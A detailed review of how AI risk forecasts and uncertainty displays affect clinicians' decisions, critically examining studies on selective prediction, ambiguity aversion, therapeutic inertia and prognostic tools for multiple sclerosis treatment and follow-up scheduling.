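The pharmacists trusted the AI more when it showed its uncertainty, but they made slightly fewer correct decisions than when it didn't. Studies of uncertainty displays often measure trust, and readers can easily mistake a rise in trust for an improvement in care.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, asked nine physicians to review outlines that an AI had drawn around infected areas on spinal scans. For half of the 30 cases, the physicians also saw a coloured map of where the outline was uncertain. The maps raised their average trust in the outlines from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and shortened their reviews. The researchers had chosen the cases so that a third of the outlines were good, a third middling and a third poor, but the average does not show whether the maps raised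 trust in the good outlines and lowered it in the poor ones, as they ideally would. The study also measured the physicians' opinions of the outlines, not whether they corrected more errors.

A display can fail because the uncertainty estimate is itself wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the model's classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent over-reliance. However, they had deliberately picked three of the six wrong classifications from cases with low uncertainty scores, so an expert who used the scores sensibly had a reason to agree with those three. The experts also never saw the images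 without scores, so the study cannot show whether the scores increased or reduced over-reliance.

The experts then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty. This mostly raised their confidence in correct classifications and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. For wrong classifications with low scores, the effect was mixed. In four responses, experts became more confident in the wrong answer because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. With only five experts, these results are weak evidence, but the last one illustrates a danger. A neurologist might similarly trust a forecast more after learning that it is uncertain for a sensible reason, such as a missing scan, even though the missing scan makes the forecast less reliable.

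### Larger studies of physicians

A survey of 420 American primary care physicians varied an AI's certainty and its recommendation together, so it could not separate their effects. The protocol, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), lists the certainty of the AI's output as one of three features that the researchers would vary at random. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues), which reported the results in September 2026, calls the same feature the AI's recommendation. Some physicians read that a patient was in the 95th percentile for compatibility with a treatment and that the AI recommended it. Others read that the patient was in the 52nd percentile and that the AI did not recommend it. The paper reports no effect of certainty on physicians' decisions.

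Giving physicians in the survey more information about the tool, including the data behind it and its AUROC, had no significant effect on their confidence or on how effective they thought the tool was. But an AUROC is the same for every patient, so this result is only weak evidence of how physicians would respond to an interval around one patient's forecast.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco have designed a more direct test, a randomised vignette trial called *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, for 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each will read eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of each of five possible diagnoses from the patient's history. They will then see an AI's output, revise their estimates, and choose and rank tests and treatments.

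The trial will vary the display in two ways. Some cases will show a 95% confidence interval, and others only a point estimate. Separately, some will show the AI's own probability, and others a Bayesian update that uses likelihood ratios to combine the AI's evidence with an earlier estimate. The update could spare clinicians the arithmetic that the Danish physicians struggled with when they used an unfamiliar AI tool. Half of each participant's cases will have deliberately misleading predictions.

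In May 2026, UCSF still listed the trial as not yet accepting participants, and it had no results. The average effect of the intervals could be hard to interpret. If intervals make clinicians more cautious about every prediction, their accuracy might rise when the AI is misleading and fall when it is right. With equal numbers of each, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers plan to examine this only as a secondary analysis, and they calculated their sample size for the average effects. The results will also depend a good deal on whether the misleading predictions come with wide or narrow intervals. Clinicians' choice of tests may be more informative than their diagnoses, because ordering another test is often the right response to a wide interval.

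### Withholding uncertain forecasts

Withholding uncertain forecasts is attractive in theory because a model is usually more accurate when it is more certain. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* describes a tool that forecasts whether people with a first episode of psychosis will recover from their symptoms. The tool assigns each forecast a category of certainty, one of which is "unsure". Its developers calculated what would happen if clinicians ignored the "unsure" forecasts, and then if they also ignored progressively more certain ones. Accuracy rose with each step, but fewer patients had a forecast that clinicians could use.

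Such a calculation leaves out clinicians' decisions for the other patients. Simulations that include these decisions usually assume that clinicians decide as if the AI did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Several of these researchers also ran the earlier experiment with a systematically biased model.

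The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could not keep up with the body's needs. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have several of these at once, and each has its own standard treatment. For each patient, the clinicians estimated the probability of each cause and chose treatments.

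Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of the six, the AI was wrong about at least one cause. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the system hid the wrong predictions and showed the message "the model defers to you". Those clinicians first had to confirm they understood that this message could appear whether or not the AI had predicted the condition.

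The table covers only the predictions that the system hid, or would have hidden. It gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | AI showed these predictions | AI hid these predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

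Seeing wrong predictions made clinicians significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the original level but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI, a relative increase of about 35%.

Hiding wrong predictions restored eight of the ten percentage points of diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when shown them, but only five of the twelve points of treatment accuracy. The researchers had named diagnosis in advance as their main outcome, and the 2025 version of the paper led with it. Diagnostic accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% with wrong predictions and 64% when the system hid them, though clinicians then missed 18% more diagnoses than they did without AI. The 2026 revision leads with treatment and moves diagnosis to an appendix, on the grounds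 that treatment is what affects patients. That is a reasonable view, but the change makes hiding wrong predictions look less effective at restoring accuracy.

The intervals in the table are wide and overlap heavily. This does not rule out real differences, because much of the width probably comes from some patients being harder to treat than others, which affects all three columns. The researchers accounted for this in their statistical model, but they compared each group only with the cases without AI, not with the other group. The improvement from 50% to 55% could therefore be due to chance. The cases without AI also always came first, so fatigue may have contributed to the later errors.

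The rule for hiding predictions was much better than any real one could be, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. They also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of the total hidden, to make the rule slightly imperfect. A real system has only its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would show clinicians some confident mistakes and hide more correct predictions.

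### Why a missing prediction can seem reassuring

Clinicians missed 41% of needed treatments when they saw the AI wrongly put the probability of the condition below 50%, and 42% when the system hid those predictions. They reacted to the missing prediction much as if the AI had judged the condition unlikely.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though the clinicians had confirmed that it did not mean this. The mistake would be understandable, because many hospital alarms and laboratory reports flag only abnormal results, so clinicians are used to treating the absence of a warning as good news.

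The other explanation they offer is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness. If no score for heart failure is shown, the clinician may not think hard enough about whether the patient has that too.

Neither explanation fits all the results. If clinicians had read a missing prediction as "no disease", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but they gave about the same number. The estimates for diagnosis are slightly more consistent with this explanation.

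Experience with decision-support tools might limit the increase in missed treatments. When the system hid predictions, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The study did not test whether chance could explain this difference. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience with the tools may not be the cause.

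An MS tool would probably withhold forecasts for patients unlike those in its training data, for example when the effective sample size is below 10. Some of these patients might have unusually aggressive disease. If the tool withheld the example patient's forecast, her neurologist might take this as a sign that she could safely go without treatment. Giving the reason, such as "too few similar patients to estimate her risk", might prevent this, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording.

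The danger may also be smaller for a tool that produces a single forecast, because if that forecast is withheld, no other prediction on the screen draws the neurologist's attention away from the missing one. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a wildlife conservation task, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding the output did reduce the harm from an inaccurate AI. But a tool that forecasts relapses, disability and brain volume side by side, and withholds only the disability forecast, would put the neurologist in much the same position as the clinicians who undertreated their patients.

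## Starting, escalating and stopping disease-modifying therapy

A neurologist who accepts the 30% forecast for the example patient still has to judge how well a drug would work for her and how much harm it might do. The simple threshold rule combines both judgements in B, the net benefit of treating someone who would progress. Separating them shows why the patients at highest risk do not always gain the most from treatment.

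### A threshold that includes the drug's effect

Let p be the patient's risk of progression without treatment and L the loss she would suffer if she progressed. The drug cuts her risk by a fraction r. It also does some harm, h, through side effects, monitoring and inconvenience, averaged over everyone who takes it. Treatment prevents progression with probability rp, so its expected gain is

rpL − h

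and the neurologist should treat her if

p > h / (rL).

This is the earlier rule in more detail. A patient who would progress without the drug gains rL − h on average by taking it, and one who would not progress loses h. Putting B = rL − h and H = h into H / (H + B) gives h / (rL).

Suppose the example patient would lose 10 units if her disease progressed, the drug halves her risk of progression, and its harm is 1 unit. Her threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20%, and her expected gain is 0.5 × 0.30 × 10 − 1, or 0.5 units, as before. The table compares her with three invented patients who have the same L and h.

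| Patient | Risk without the drug | Drug cuts risk by | Threshold | Progressions prevented per 100 such patients | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example patient | 30% | 50% | 20% | 15 | +0.5 |
| High risk, weak response | 60% | 20% | 50% | 12 | +0.2 |
| High risk, very weak response | 60% | 10% | 100% | 6 | −0.4 |
| Low risk, strong response | 15% | 80% | 12.5% | 12 | +0.2 |

The high-risk patient with a weak response has twice the example patient's risk but gains less than half as much from the drug. If it cut that patient's risk by only 10%, it would do more harm than good, however high the risk was.

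Escalation, which means switching to a stronger drug, follows the same logic. If a second drug cuts the risk by 70% instead of 50% but does 2 units of harm instead of 1, switching is worthwhile when the extra risk reduction outweighs the extra harm. This requires p to be above 1 / (0.2 × 10), or 50%. At 30%, the stronger drug would be 0.1 units better for the example patient than no treatment, but worse than the first drug.

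The p in this calculation is still the risk without treatment. If she were already taking the first drug and a model estimated her risk on it at 30%, her untreated risk would be 60%, and she should switch. So a neurologist has to know which treatment a forecast assumes.

### When high-risk patients respond less

Cardiovascular prevention is simpler because statins cut the risk of heart attack and stroke by roughly the same proportion in people at high and low risk. Since r is nearly constant, a risk score such as QRISK3 is a good guide to who will benefit. The same may not be true in MS, where the patients most likely to progress can be those whom current drugs help least.

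*Extrapolating from trials to clinic* (Bielekova, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined the published results of 61 randomised trials with 46,611 participants. Disability progressed faster in placebo groups that had more relapses or had had MS for longer. The drugs slowed progression most in groups with many relapses and active brain lesions, and least in groups that were older or had had the disease for longer. A long history of MS therefore raises p and lowers r. The harm from treatment also grows with age, disability and other illnesses, partly because infections become more dangerous.

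The team put these relationships into a free online estimator of benefit and harm. It would tend to favour treatment for someone like the example patient, who is 34 and two years past diagnosis. However, its benefit estimates rely on averages for whole trial groups, and a trend across groups may not hold for the individuals within them. Bielekova and colleagues also checked the estimates against real patients by comparing each person's measured course with the course their model predicted without treatment. If the model predicted too fast a decline, the drugs would look more effective than they were.

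They conclude that the drugs are more likely to harm than help patients whom the main trials would have excluded. That group would include many people, since 98% of the trials in relapsing–remitting MS excluded anyone who needed a cane. But the trials contain little direct evidence about such patients, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating trends and on a non-randomised cohort.

People with two copies of APOE4 are more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, and also more likely to have brain swelling or bleeding if they take the anti-amyloid drugs lecanemab or donanemab. A memory clinic would therefore need more than a forecast of rapid decline to decide about treatment. In polycystic kidney disease, doctors mainly offer tolvaptan to patients whose kidney function is likely to decline quickly. The drug causes heavy urination and occasionally serious liver injury, side effects that are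 hard to justify for someone whose kidneys might last a lifetime without it.

### How ambiguity aversion affects the choice

If the neurologist has to decide today, the expected gain depends only on the mean risk, not on the width of the interval. But many people are somewhat averse to ambiguity. In the classic test, they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, although they have no reason to think the unknown mix is worse.

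Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, worked out how ambiguity aversion would affect medical decisions. An ambiguity-averse doctor becomes more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is uncertain, but less inclined when the treatment's effect is uncertain.

*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) sets out the mathematics behind both results. Suppose a patient's risk is either high or low, and the doctor thinks the high value is correct with probability μ. For each option, the doctor works out the expected outcome under each risk, EU(high) and EU(low), and then the option's overall value:

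V = μ × φ(EU(high)) + (1 − μ) × φ(EU(low)).

If φ is a straight line, V ranks the options by their average outcome, as the threshold rule does. For an ambiguity-averse doctor, φ flattens as outcomes improve, so a scenario that is worse than average lowers V by more than one that is better by the same amount raises it.

The table applies this idea to the example patient. Her outcome is worth 10 units if she does not progress. Progression lowers this by 10, and the drug's harm lowers it by 1. In the upper half of the table, her untreated risk may be 10% or 50%, and the drug halves it. In the lower half, her untreated risk is known to be 30%, but the drug may cut it by 10% or by 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last column gives the worse case a 75% weight instead of using the curve.

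| What is uncertain | Option | Worse case | Better case | Plain average | Average with 75% weight on the worse case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her risk | Do not treat | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Her risk | Treat | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| The drug's effect | Do not treat | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| The drug's effect | Treat | 6.3 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

By the plain average, treatment gains half a unit in both halves of the table. When the patient's risk is uncertain, treatment does the most good if her risk turns out to be high, so it narrows the gap between the two cases from 4 units to 2. An ambiguity-averse neurologist values the narrower gap, so the advantage of treating doubles to 1 unit. When the drug's effect is uncertain, leaving her untreated gives 7 units in either case and treating her creates a gap, so the same neurologist would leave her untreated.

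The MS patient's diagnosis is certain, but her uncertain prognosis plays the same role in the calculation as an uncertain diagnosis would, because the drug helps most if the higher risk estimate is correct. The model therefore predicts that showing an interval around the patient's untreated risk will make an ambiguity-averse neurologist more inclined to treat, and that a wider interval with the same mean will have a stronger effect. An interval around the drug's benefit should make the neurologist less inclined to treat. A developer who displays only one of these intervals could unintentionally bias the decision.

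If a further test is available, uncertainty about the risk makes the doctor more willing to test rather than do nothing, but also more willing to treat without testing. The model predicts less testing by people who dislike not knowing what a test will show, whichever kind of uncertainty they face.

Economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is irrational or a sensible form of caution. In the lower half of the table, the ambiguity-averse neurologist withholds the drug and gives up half a unit on average. *Decision Thresholds* cites the economist Fleurbaey's argument that bodies which approve treatments or write guidelines should not let their own dislike of uncertainty affect their recommendations.

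### Therapeutic inertia among Spanish neurologists

Therapeutic inertia is the failure to start or step up treatment when the evidence calls for it. In *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis*, Saposnik, Sempere and colleagues (2017) tested whether neurologists who are more averse to ambiguity show more inertia. They surveyed 96 neurologists in Spain, two-thirds of them MS specialists. The team included staff from Roche, which sells MS drugs.

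The neurologists first made nine choices between an even chance of winning €400 and a gamble for the same prize with partly unknown odds. The researchers classified the 23% who took the even chance every time as highly ambiguity-averse. The neurologists then chose treatments for 20 written cases. The researchers classified a neurologist as showing inertia if, in at least one case, he or she did not escalate treatment for a patient who had relapsed and developed new brain lesions while taking a drug.

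Among neurologists who were highly averse to ambiguity, 86.4% showed inertia, compared with 63.5% of the others. After adjustment for other characteristics, the highly averse group's odds of inertia were about seven times as high, but the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 39) because the group included only 22 neurologists.

This result fits the prediction for uncertain treatment effects, though it seems at first to contradict the prediction that ambiguity aversion favours treatment. The patients' disease was plainly active, but the neurologists could not know how well a stronger drug would work or what harm it would do. Saposnik and colleagues point out that doctors usually know less about the benefits of escalating than about those of continuing the current treatment. However, the study did not vary the uncertainty in the cases, so it did not test this explanation.

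Another result makes the link less convincing. The neurologists also chose between a treatment with a known 50% probability of survival and one with an unknown probability. Of those who always preferred the known probability, 76.9% showed inertia, compared with 65.7% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. If a dislike of medical uncertainty caused the inertia, choices about survival should predict it at least as well as choices about money.

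The measure of inertia was also crude, because it treated a neurologist who failed once to escalate the same as one who never escalated. When the researchers used the European Medicines Agency's criteria for escalation, the share of neurologists showing inertia fell from 68.8% to 29.2%. Some apparent inertia may therefore reflect disagreement about when a stronger drug is justified.

### Training neurologists with traffic lights

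Saposnik, Mamdani and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Lights Intervention Reduces Therapeutic Inertia*, tried to reduce inertia with a simple rule. They randomly assigned 90 neurologists in Argentina to a short training session or no training, then gave them all the same 10 written cases. Roche funded the trial but had no part in its design or analysis.

In a session of five to seven minutes, neurologists were taught to treat a relapse together with new brain lesions as a red light, meaning they should stop and think, then step up treatment. Either sign alone was a yellow light, meaning they should reassess the patient within 6 to 12 months. A green light meant continuing the same treatment. The aid was a rule for acting on facts already in the case, not an AI forecast, and it gave no probabilities.

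| | No training | Traffic-light training |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologists showing inertia in at least one case | 37 of 45 (82%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Decisions showing inertia | 87 of 360 (24.2%) | 66 of 360 (18.3%) |
| Average number of cases with inertia, out of 8 | 1.93 | 1.47 |

The training prevented about 6 failures to step up treatment in every 100 decisions, a relative reduction of about a quarter. The paper also reports a 68% reduction and says that undertreated patients would fall from 24 to 10 in every 100, but neither claim matches its results. The 68% seems to come from an adjusted difference of 0.68 cases per neurologist, which is not a percentage.

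Even the smaller effect could be due to chance. The unadjusted difference was 0.46 cases per neurologist and, given how much the neurologists varied, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.1. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, specialty, experience and attitudes to risk.

The correct decision in all eight cases in the table was to start or escalate treatment. The researchers wrote two other cases to detect overtreatment, but the article does not report how neurologists handled them. Without those results, it is unclear whether the training helped neurologists recognise patients who needed stronger drugs or made them more willing to prescribe in general. The neurologists also took the test straight after the training, and the effect might fade over time.

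The trial suggests that linking a risk level to an action can change what neurologists choose, at least on paper. In the oncology trial, adding a survival forecast to written cases changed clinicians' estimates a great deal but hardly changed their recommendations. Telling the example patient's neurologist which treatments are worth considering at a 30% risk might have more effect than giving the number alone, but it would also make a wrong forecast more dangerous.

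### EBDiMS, a prognostic calculator for MS

EBDiMS (Evidence-Based Decision Support Tool in Multiple Sclerosis) is a web-based calculator that researchers have tested against specialists and shown to patients. It searches the records of 717 people from a long-running study in London, Ontario, and finds those most like the patient in features such as sex, age at first symptoms and number of early relapses. It then gives the typical number of years those people took to reach a milestone, such as secondary progressive MS or an EDSS of 6, at which a person needs a walking aid.

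Galea, Lederer and colleagues compared the web-based calculator with 17 neurologists who specialised in MS in *A Web-based tool for personalized prediction of long-term disease course*. The neurologists read 40 summaries of real past patients and predicted when, if ever, each would reach various milestones within 30 years. They also estimated how precise each prediction was. The researchers scored accuracy on a scale where 0 was perfect and 0.5 was no better than chance. The calculator and the specialists both scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

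The neurologists were much less consistent. Their predictions for the same patient differed by as much as 27 years. Four cases appeared twice without the neurologists' knowledge, and a neurologist's two predictions for the same case differed by 3.3 years on average. About 2% of predictions were impossible, such as a patient reaching a more severe stage before a milder one.

Galea and colleagues conclude that the calculator is more useful to specialists because it is equally accurate and always consistent. Consistency would spare patients from hearing a different prognosis from each doctor in a clinic, but a consistent calculator can still repeat the same error. The cases came from the Ontario study that supplies the calculator's data, which probably gave it an advantage, and the neurologists had no scans. Nobody asked them to choose a treatment or to revise their predictions after seeing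 the calculator's.

Kosch, Schiffmann and colleagues later showed EBDiMS forecasts to 90 patients in Hamburg and recorded the patients' own expectations before and afterwards (*Long-Term Prognostic Counselling in People with Multiple Sclerosis*). Those who expected to reach a milestone gave about the same number of years both times, and their estimates remained more optimistic than the calculator's, which averaged 17 years to EDSS 6. More than half did not think the forecast applied to them. Their doubt was partly reasonable, since the Ontario data came from untreated people between 1972 and 2000, and the researchers had described the data as a kind of worst case.

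The patients' expectations did change in another way, although the paper's abstract says that they did not change significantly.

| Patients who expected ever to reach EDSS 6 | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Without disease-modifying drugs | 78% | 88% |
| With disease-modifying drugs | 52% | 71% |
| Difference | 26 points | 17 points |

After the forecast, more patients expected to need a walking aid, but the apparent benefit of the drugs shrank. In terms of the threshold, p rose, but r fell enough to lower rp, which determines the benefit. The comparison is rough because these figures are shares of a group, not each patient's own estimate of risk. A bleak forecast could make treatment seem less worthwhile if patients take it to mean that the drugs will not help them. The forecast contained no information about drugs, and the study did not track which drugs patients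 chose to take.

Nearly all the patients would recommend the calculator, although 43% reported at least some worry and two had acute stress reactions that needed a psychologist's help. The team invited 126 people and 36 declined, most often because they were anxious about the forecast, so the participants were probably better able to cope with bad news than patients in general.

### Newer tools for progression risk

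Fuchs and colleagues published two free online tools in 2026. One is their quick points score, the DAAE-M, which they extended to show rates of progression by type of drug. Its forecasts were reasonably well calibrated in three of the four risk groups but differed from the observed rate in the low-risk group. The table shows the share of patients who developed secondary progressive MS within five years, grouped by the drug they were taking at the start.

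| Risk group | Low-efficacy drug | High-efficacy drug | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.7 points |
| Low | 12.3% | 8.7% | 3.6 points |
| Medium | 24.4% | 18.8% | 5.6 points |
| High | 35.5% | 25.4% | 10.1 points |

If the drugs were responsible for these gaps, giving 100 very-low-risk patients a stronger drug would prevent about two progressions, compared with ten among 100 high-risk patients. If each progression counts as a loss of 10 units and the stronger drug's extra harm as 1 unit per patient, only the high-risk group would gain from switching, and the gain would be very small. But patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so the gaps may have other causes. When the team defined progression by a fixed rule based on EDSS scores, it was slightly more common among very-low-risk patients on stronger drugs than among those on weaker ones (7.0% against 4.9%), though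 that difference could be due to chance.

The other tool, ELIE, makes a new five-year forecast at each clinic visit, using only the treatment the patient has had up to then. The team sorted patients into ten groups by forecast risk. In nine groups, test patients progressed at close to the same rate as the patients used to build the model. In the highest-risk group, test patients progressed at a lower rate, 18.8% compared with 21.5%, so the model would tend to overestimate risk for the patients most likely to be considered for stronger drugs.

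ELIE uses a patient's treatment history to forecast the course of their MS, but the forecast does not show what changing drugs would do. Patients who have switched to a stronger drug may have a high forecast risk because their MS was severe enough to need it. A neurologist who concluded that switching had raised their risk would have cause and effect backwards.

*Correlation Is Not Prediction* argues that studies of MRI scans in MS should produce statements a clinician can act on. Its example is a patient with two new lesions after a year of treatment, whose risk of further disease activity or disability over two years is 72%, with an interval of 67% to 77%. Such a forecast would be far more useful than a correlation. But to decide whether to escalate, the neurologist would also need the patient's risk on the stronger drug.

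### Choosing among drugs

Some tools do give a separate forecast for each drug. In *Validating therapy decisions by reasons for therapy switch in relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis*, Sakr, Havla and Mansmann used 3,768 courses of treatment from a French registry to test two algorithms that rank six drugs for each patient. One ranks them by the risk of relapse and the other by the risk of disability progression confirmed after three months.

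The rankings for preventing relapses and for preventing progression agreed on the best drug no more often than chance. Natalizumab, a high-efficacy drug, usually ranked first for relapses. Teriflunomide or interferon beta, which are usually classed as weaker, often ranked first for progression. It would be surprising if these drugs protected patients better than stronger ones. Doctors tend to give weaker drugs to people with milder MS, so the progression ranking may reflect those patients' milder disease rather than the drugs' effects.

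The algorithms also report the uncertainty of each ranking, measured as entropy. Zero means that one order of the top three drugs is clearly preferred, and 4.78 means that all 120 possible orders are equally likely. The median was 0.54 for relapse and 0.95 for progression, about as uncertain as choosing between two or three equally likely orders. Both rankings were fairly certain, yet they favored different drugs. A ranking with low entropy can still be wrong or based on an outcome that matters less to the patient.

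The accompanying app can also weigh each drug's benefit against its harms. In one example, a patient's risk of relapse over 18 months was 17.7% on natalizumab and 21.3% on dimethyl fumarate, so natalizumab ranked first on risk alone. The app then applied a harm threshold of 20% to natalizumab and 10% to dimethyl fumarate. It recommended dimethyl fumarate because natalizumab's relapse risk was only 3.6 points lower, while its threshold was 10 points higher.

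Those thresholds are value judgements, and a patient who feared relapses more than side effects might set them differently. They are also the same for everyone taking a given drug, although the harm varies between patients. For example, natalizumab can cause PML, a serious brain infection, mainly in people who carry the JC virus. The registry had no data on patients' antibodies to the virus or their other illnesses, so the algorithms could not account for either.

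Calibration varied with the outcome and with the reason for changing treatment. The algorithms discriminated better for progression, with a c-statistic of 0.78, than for relapse, at 0.64. These figures measure how well the algorithms predict outcomes on the drugs patients took, not whether a patient would have done better on the top-ranked drug.

Randomised trials compare drugs more fairly. In *Personalized Treatment Response in Progressive MS*, Bovis, Kappos and colleagues (2025) used trial data to develop a score that predicts how individuals will respond, but they present it as a proof of concept. Of the four studies of individual treatment effects that Budil and colleagues reviewed, only one reported standard calibration figures. That study used trial data from 843 people and tested its model on 713 people from another trial. The model's relapse forecasts were well calibrated, with a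 calibration slope of 1.06 (1 is ideal). Its AUROC for disability progression was only 0.59, little better than guessing.

It is also unclear whether these newer tools would change what neurologists prescribe. Their developers tested them on past patients' records or data from finished trials, so no neurologist used the forecasts to choose a treatment. Like the older MS models, none has been tested in a trial in clinical practice. The only randomised evidence here on MS treatment choices comes from the traffic-light training, which involved no forecast.

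### Stopping treatment

A patient should stop a drug when rpL falls below h. This becomes more likely with age, because relapses become rarer and the drug more harmful. *De‐Escalation of Disease‐Modifying Therapy in Multiple Sclerosis* describes an Austrian score, VIADISCC, that estimates the risk of renewed disease from age, MRI activity and time since the last relapse. It also cites an analysis of many studies in which the risk of relapse after stopping fell below 1% in people who were over 60 or had been stable for a long time.

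Unlike most of the evidence on starting and escalating, trials of stopping measure rp directly, as the difference between people who stop and people who continue. DOT-MS was a randomised trial in people who had been stable on a first-line drug for at least five years. *Should we stay or should we go?* reports that 8 of the 45 people who stopped had renewed disease activity within a median of about 15 months, compared with none of those who continued. The researchers ended the trial early because of this.

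With a difference of 8 in 45, about 5.6 people would have to continue the drug to prevent one case of renewed activity. Continuing is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one case is more than 5.6 times the harm of taking the drug over that period. Most of the cases were new lesions on scans, and only two people had relapses. Someone who sees a silent lesion as an early sign of disability would probably continue, but someone who cares mainly about symptoms might reasonably stop. The 5.6 is also very uncertain because there were so few cases.

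The DISCOMS trial tested stopping therapy in people aged 55 and over. According to *Modulation of the immunological and neuroinflammatory microenvironment in older people*, the trial could not establish that stopping was about as safe as continuing. In a later extension, neither group had any relapses and new lesions were rare.

Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic have used DISCOMS to test a machine-learning tool for deciding whether to stop treatment. NeurologyLive's *Using Machine Learning for Risk Prediction in Multiple Sclerosis Following DMT Discontinuation* (2025) reports that they built it from the records of 1,104 patients, 184 of whom had stopped treatment. The tool forecasts the risk of a relapse or new lesions within two years, which averaged 12.6% for people who stopped. Marisa McGinley, who presented the work, said that the most important factor was age for some patients and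 how long they had taken their drug for others.

If 12.6% of the 184 people who stopped had renewed activity, only about 23 people did, so one patient's forecast probably has a wide interval. NeurologyLive reports that the tool performed similarly in the clinic's patients and in DISCOMS, but gives no calibration figures. To use the forecast, a neurologist would also need to know the patient's risk while staying on the drug, because a patient with a 12.6% risk after stopping and a 10% risk while continuing would lose little by stopping.

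## Scheduling follow-up visits and conversations

Whether or not the example patient starts treatment, her neurologist has to decide when to see her next. Her disability could worsen unnoticed for months if the gap is too long, but visits that are too frequent will waste her time and take up appointments that other patients need. Researchers have tested schedules based on risk forecasts in trials with real patients, mostly in screening programmes and hospitals. They have also tested whether forecasts can prompt cancer doctors to talk with patients who may be near death about the care they want.

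### The longest interval under a risk limit

A simple way to set the interval is to limit the risk that the patient will have the outcome before the next visit. Let h be the yearly hazard, the rate at which the outcome occurs among people who have not yet had it, and assume that it stays constant. The probability of going t years without the outcome is then e^(−ht), so the risk over that time is

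1 − e^(−ht).

Setting this equal to a limit L and solving for t gives the longest interval that respects the limit:

t = −ln(1 − L) / h.

With a limit L of 2.5%, −ln(1 − L) is 0.0253. A patient with a hazard of 1% a year can therefore wait about 2.5 years, and one with a hazard of 5% a year can wait about six months.

Suppose the 1% is an estimate with an uncertainty interval that reaches 2%. A clinician who plans for the upper bound would see the patient after 15 months instead of 30. This protects patients whose hazard is higher than the forecast, but it means extra visits for everyone else. A clinician who only wants to keep the average risk among such patients under the limit can use the mean, as in the decision to treat, because over short periods the risk rises almost linearly with the hazard.

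The example patient's 30% risk over two years implies a hazard of about 18% a year. With a 2.5% limit, she would return every seven weeks, which makes little sense when progression takes six months to confirm. The table applies an invented limit of 10% to her forecast and to both ends of its uncertainty interval.

| Two-year risk | Yearly hazard | Longest interval with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
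| 17% (lower bound) | 9% | 14 months |
| 30% (forecast) | 18% | 7 months |
| 43% (upper bound) | 28% | 4.5 months |

Over-reliance on a wrong forecast would distort the schedule too. With Model B's 15%, her neurologist would wait almost 16 months.

The rule has two weaknesses. Her forecast covers two years as a whole and does not indicate when in that time the risk is highest, so the constant hazard is a guess. The limit also takes no account of what a visit costs or how much harm a delay does. Let c be the cost of a visit and d the cost of finding a progression one year late. A patient who progresses between visits waits half an interval on average, so the yearly cost is about c/t + hdt/2, which is lowest when

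t = √(2c / (hd)).

Doubling the hazard shortens the interval by about 30% under this formula and by 50% under a fixed risk limit. A schedule based on a fixed limit is therefore more sensitive to the forecast, including any error in it.

### Individual intervals for diabetic eye screening

The most direct test of such a rule was a trial in Liverpool of screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes can do to the retina. Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, usually once a year, to find this damage while doctors can still prevent sight loss. In *Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Broadbent, Wang and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 4,534 people aged 12 or over to annual screening or to individual intervals of 6, 12 or 24 months.

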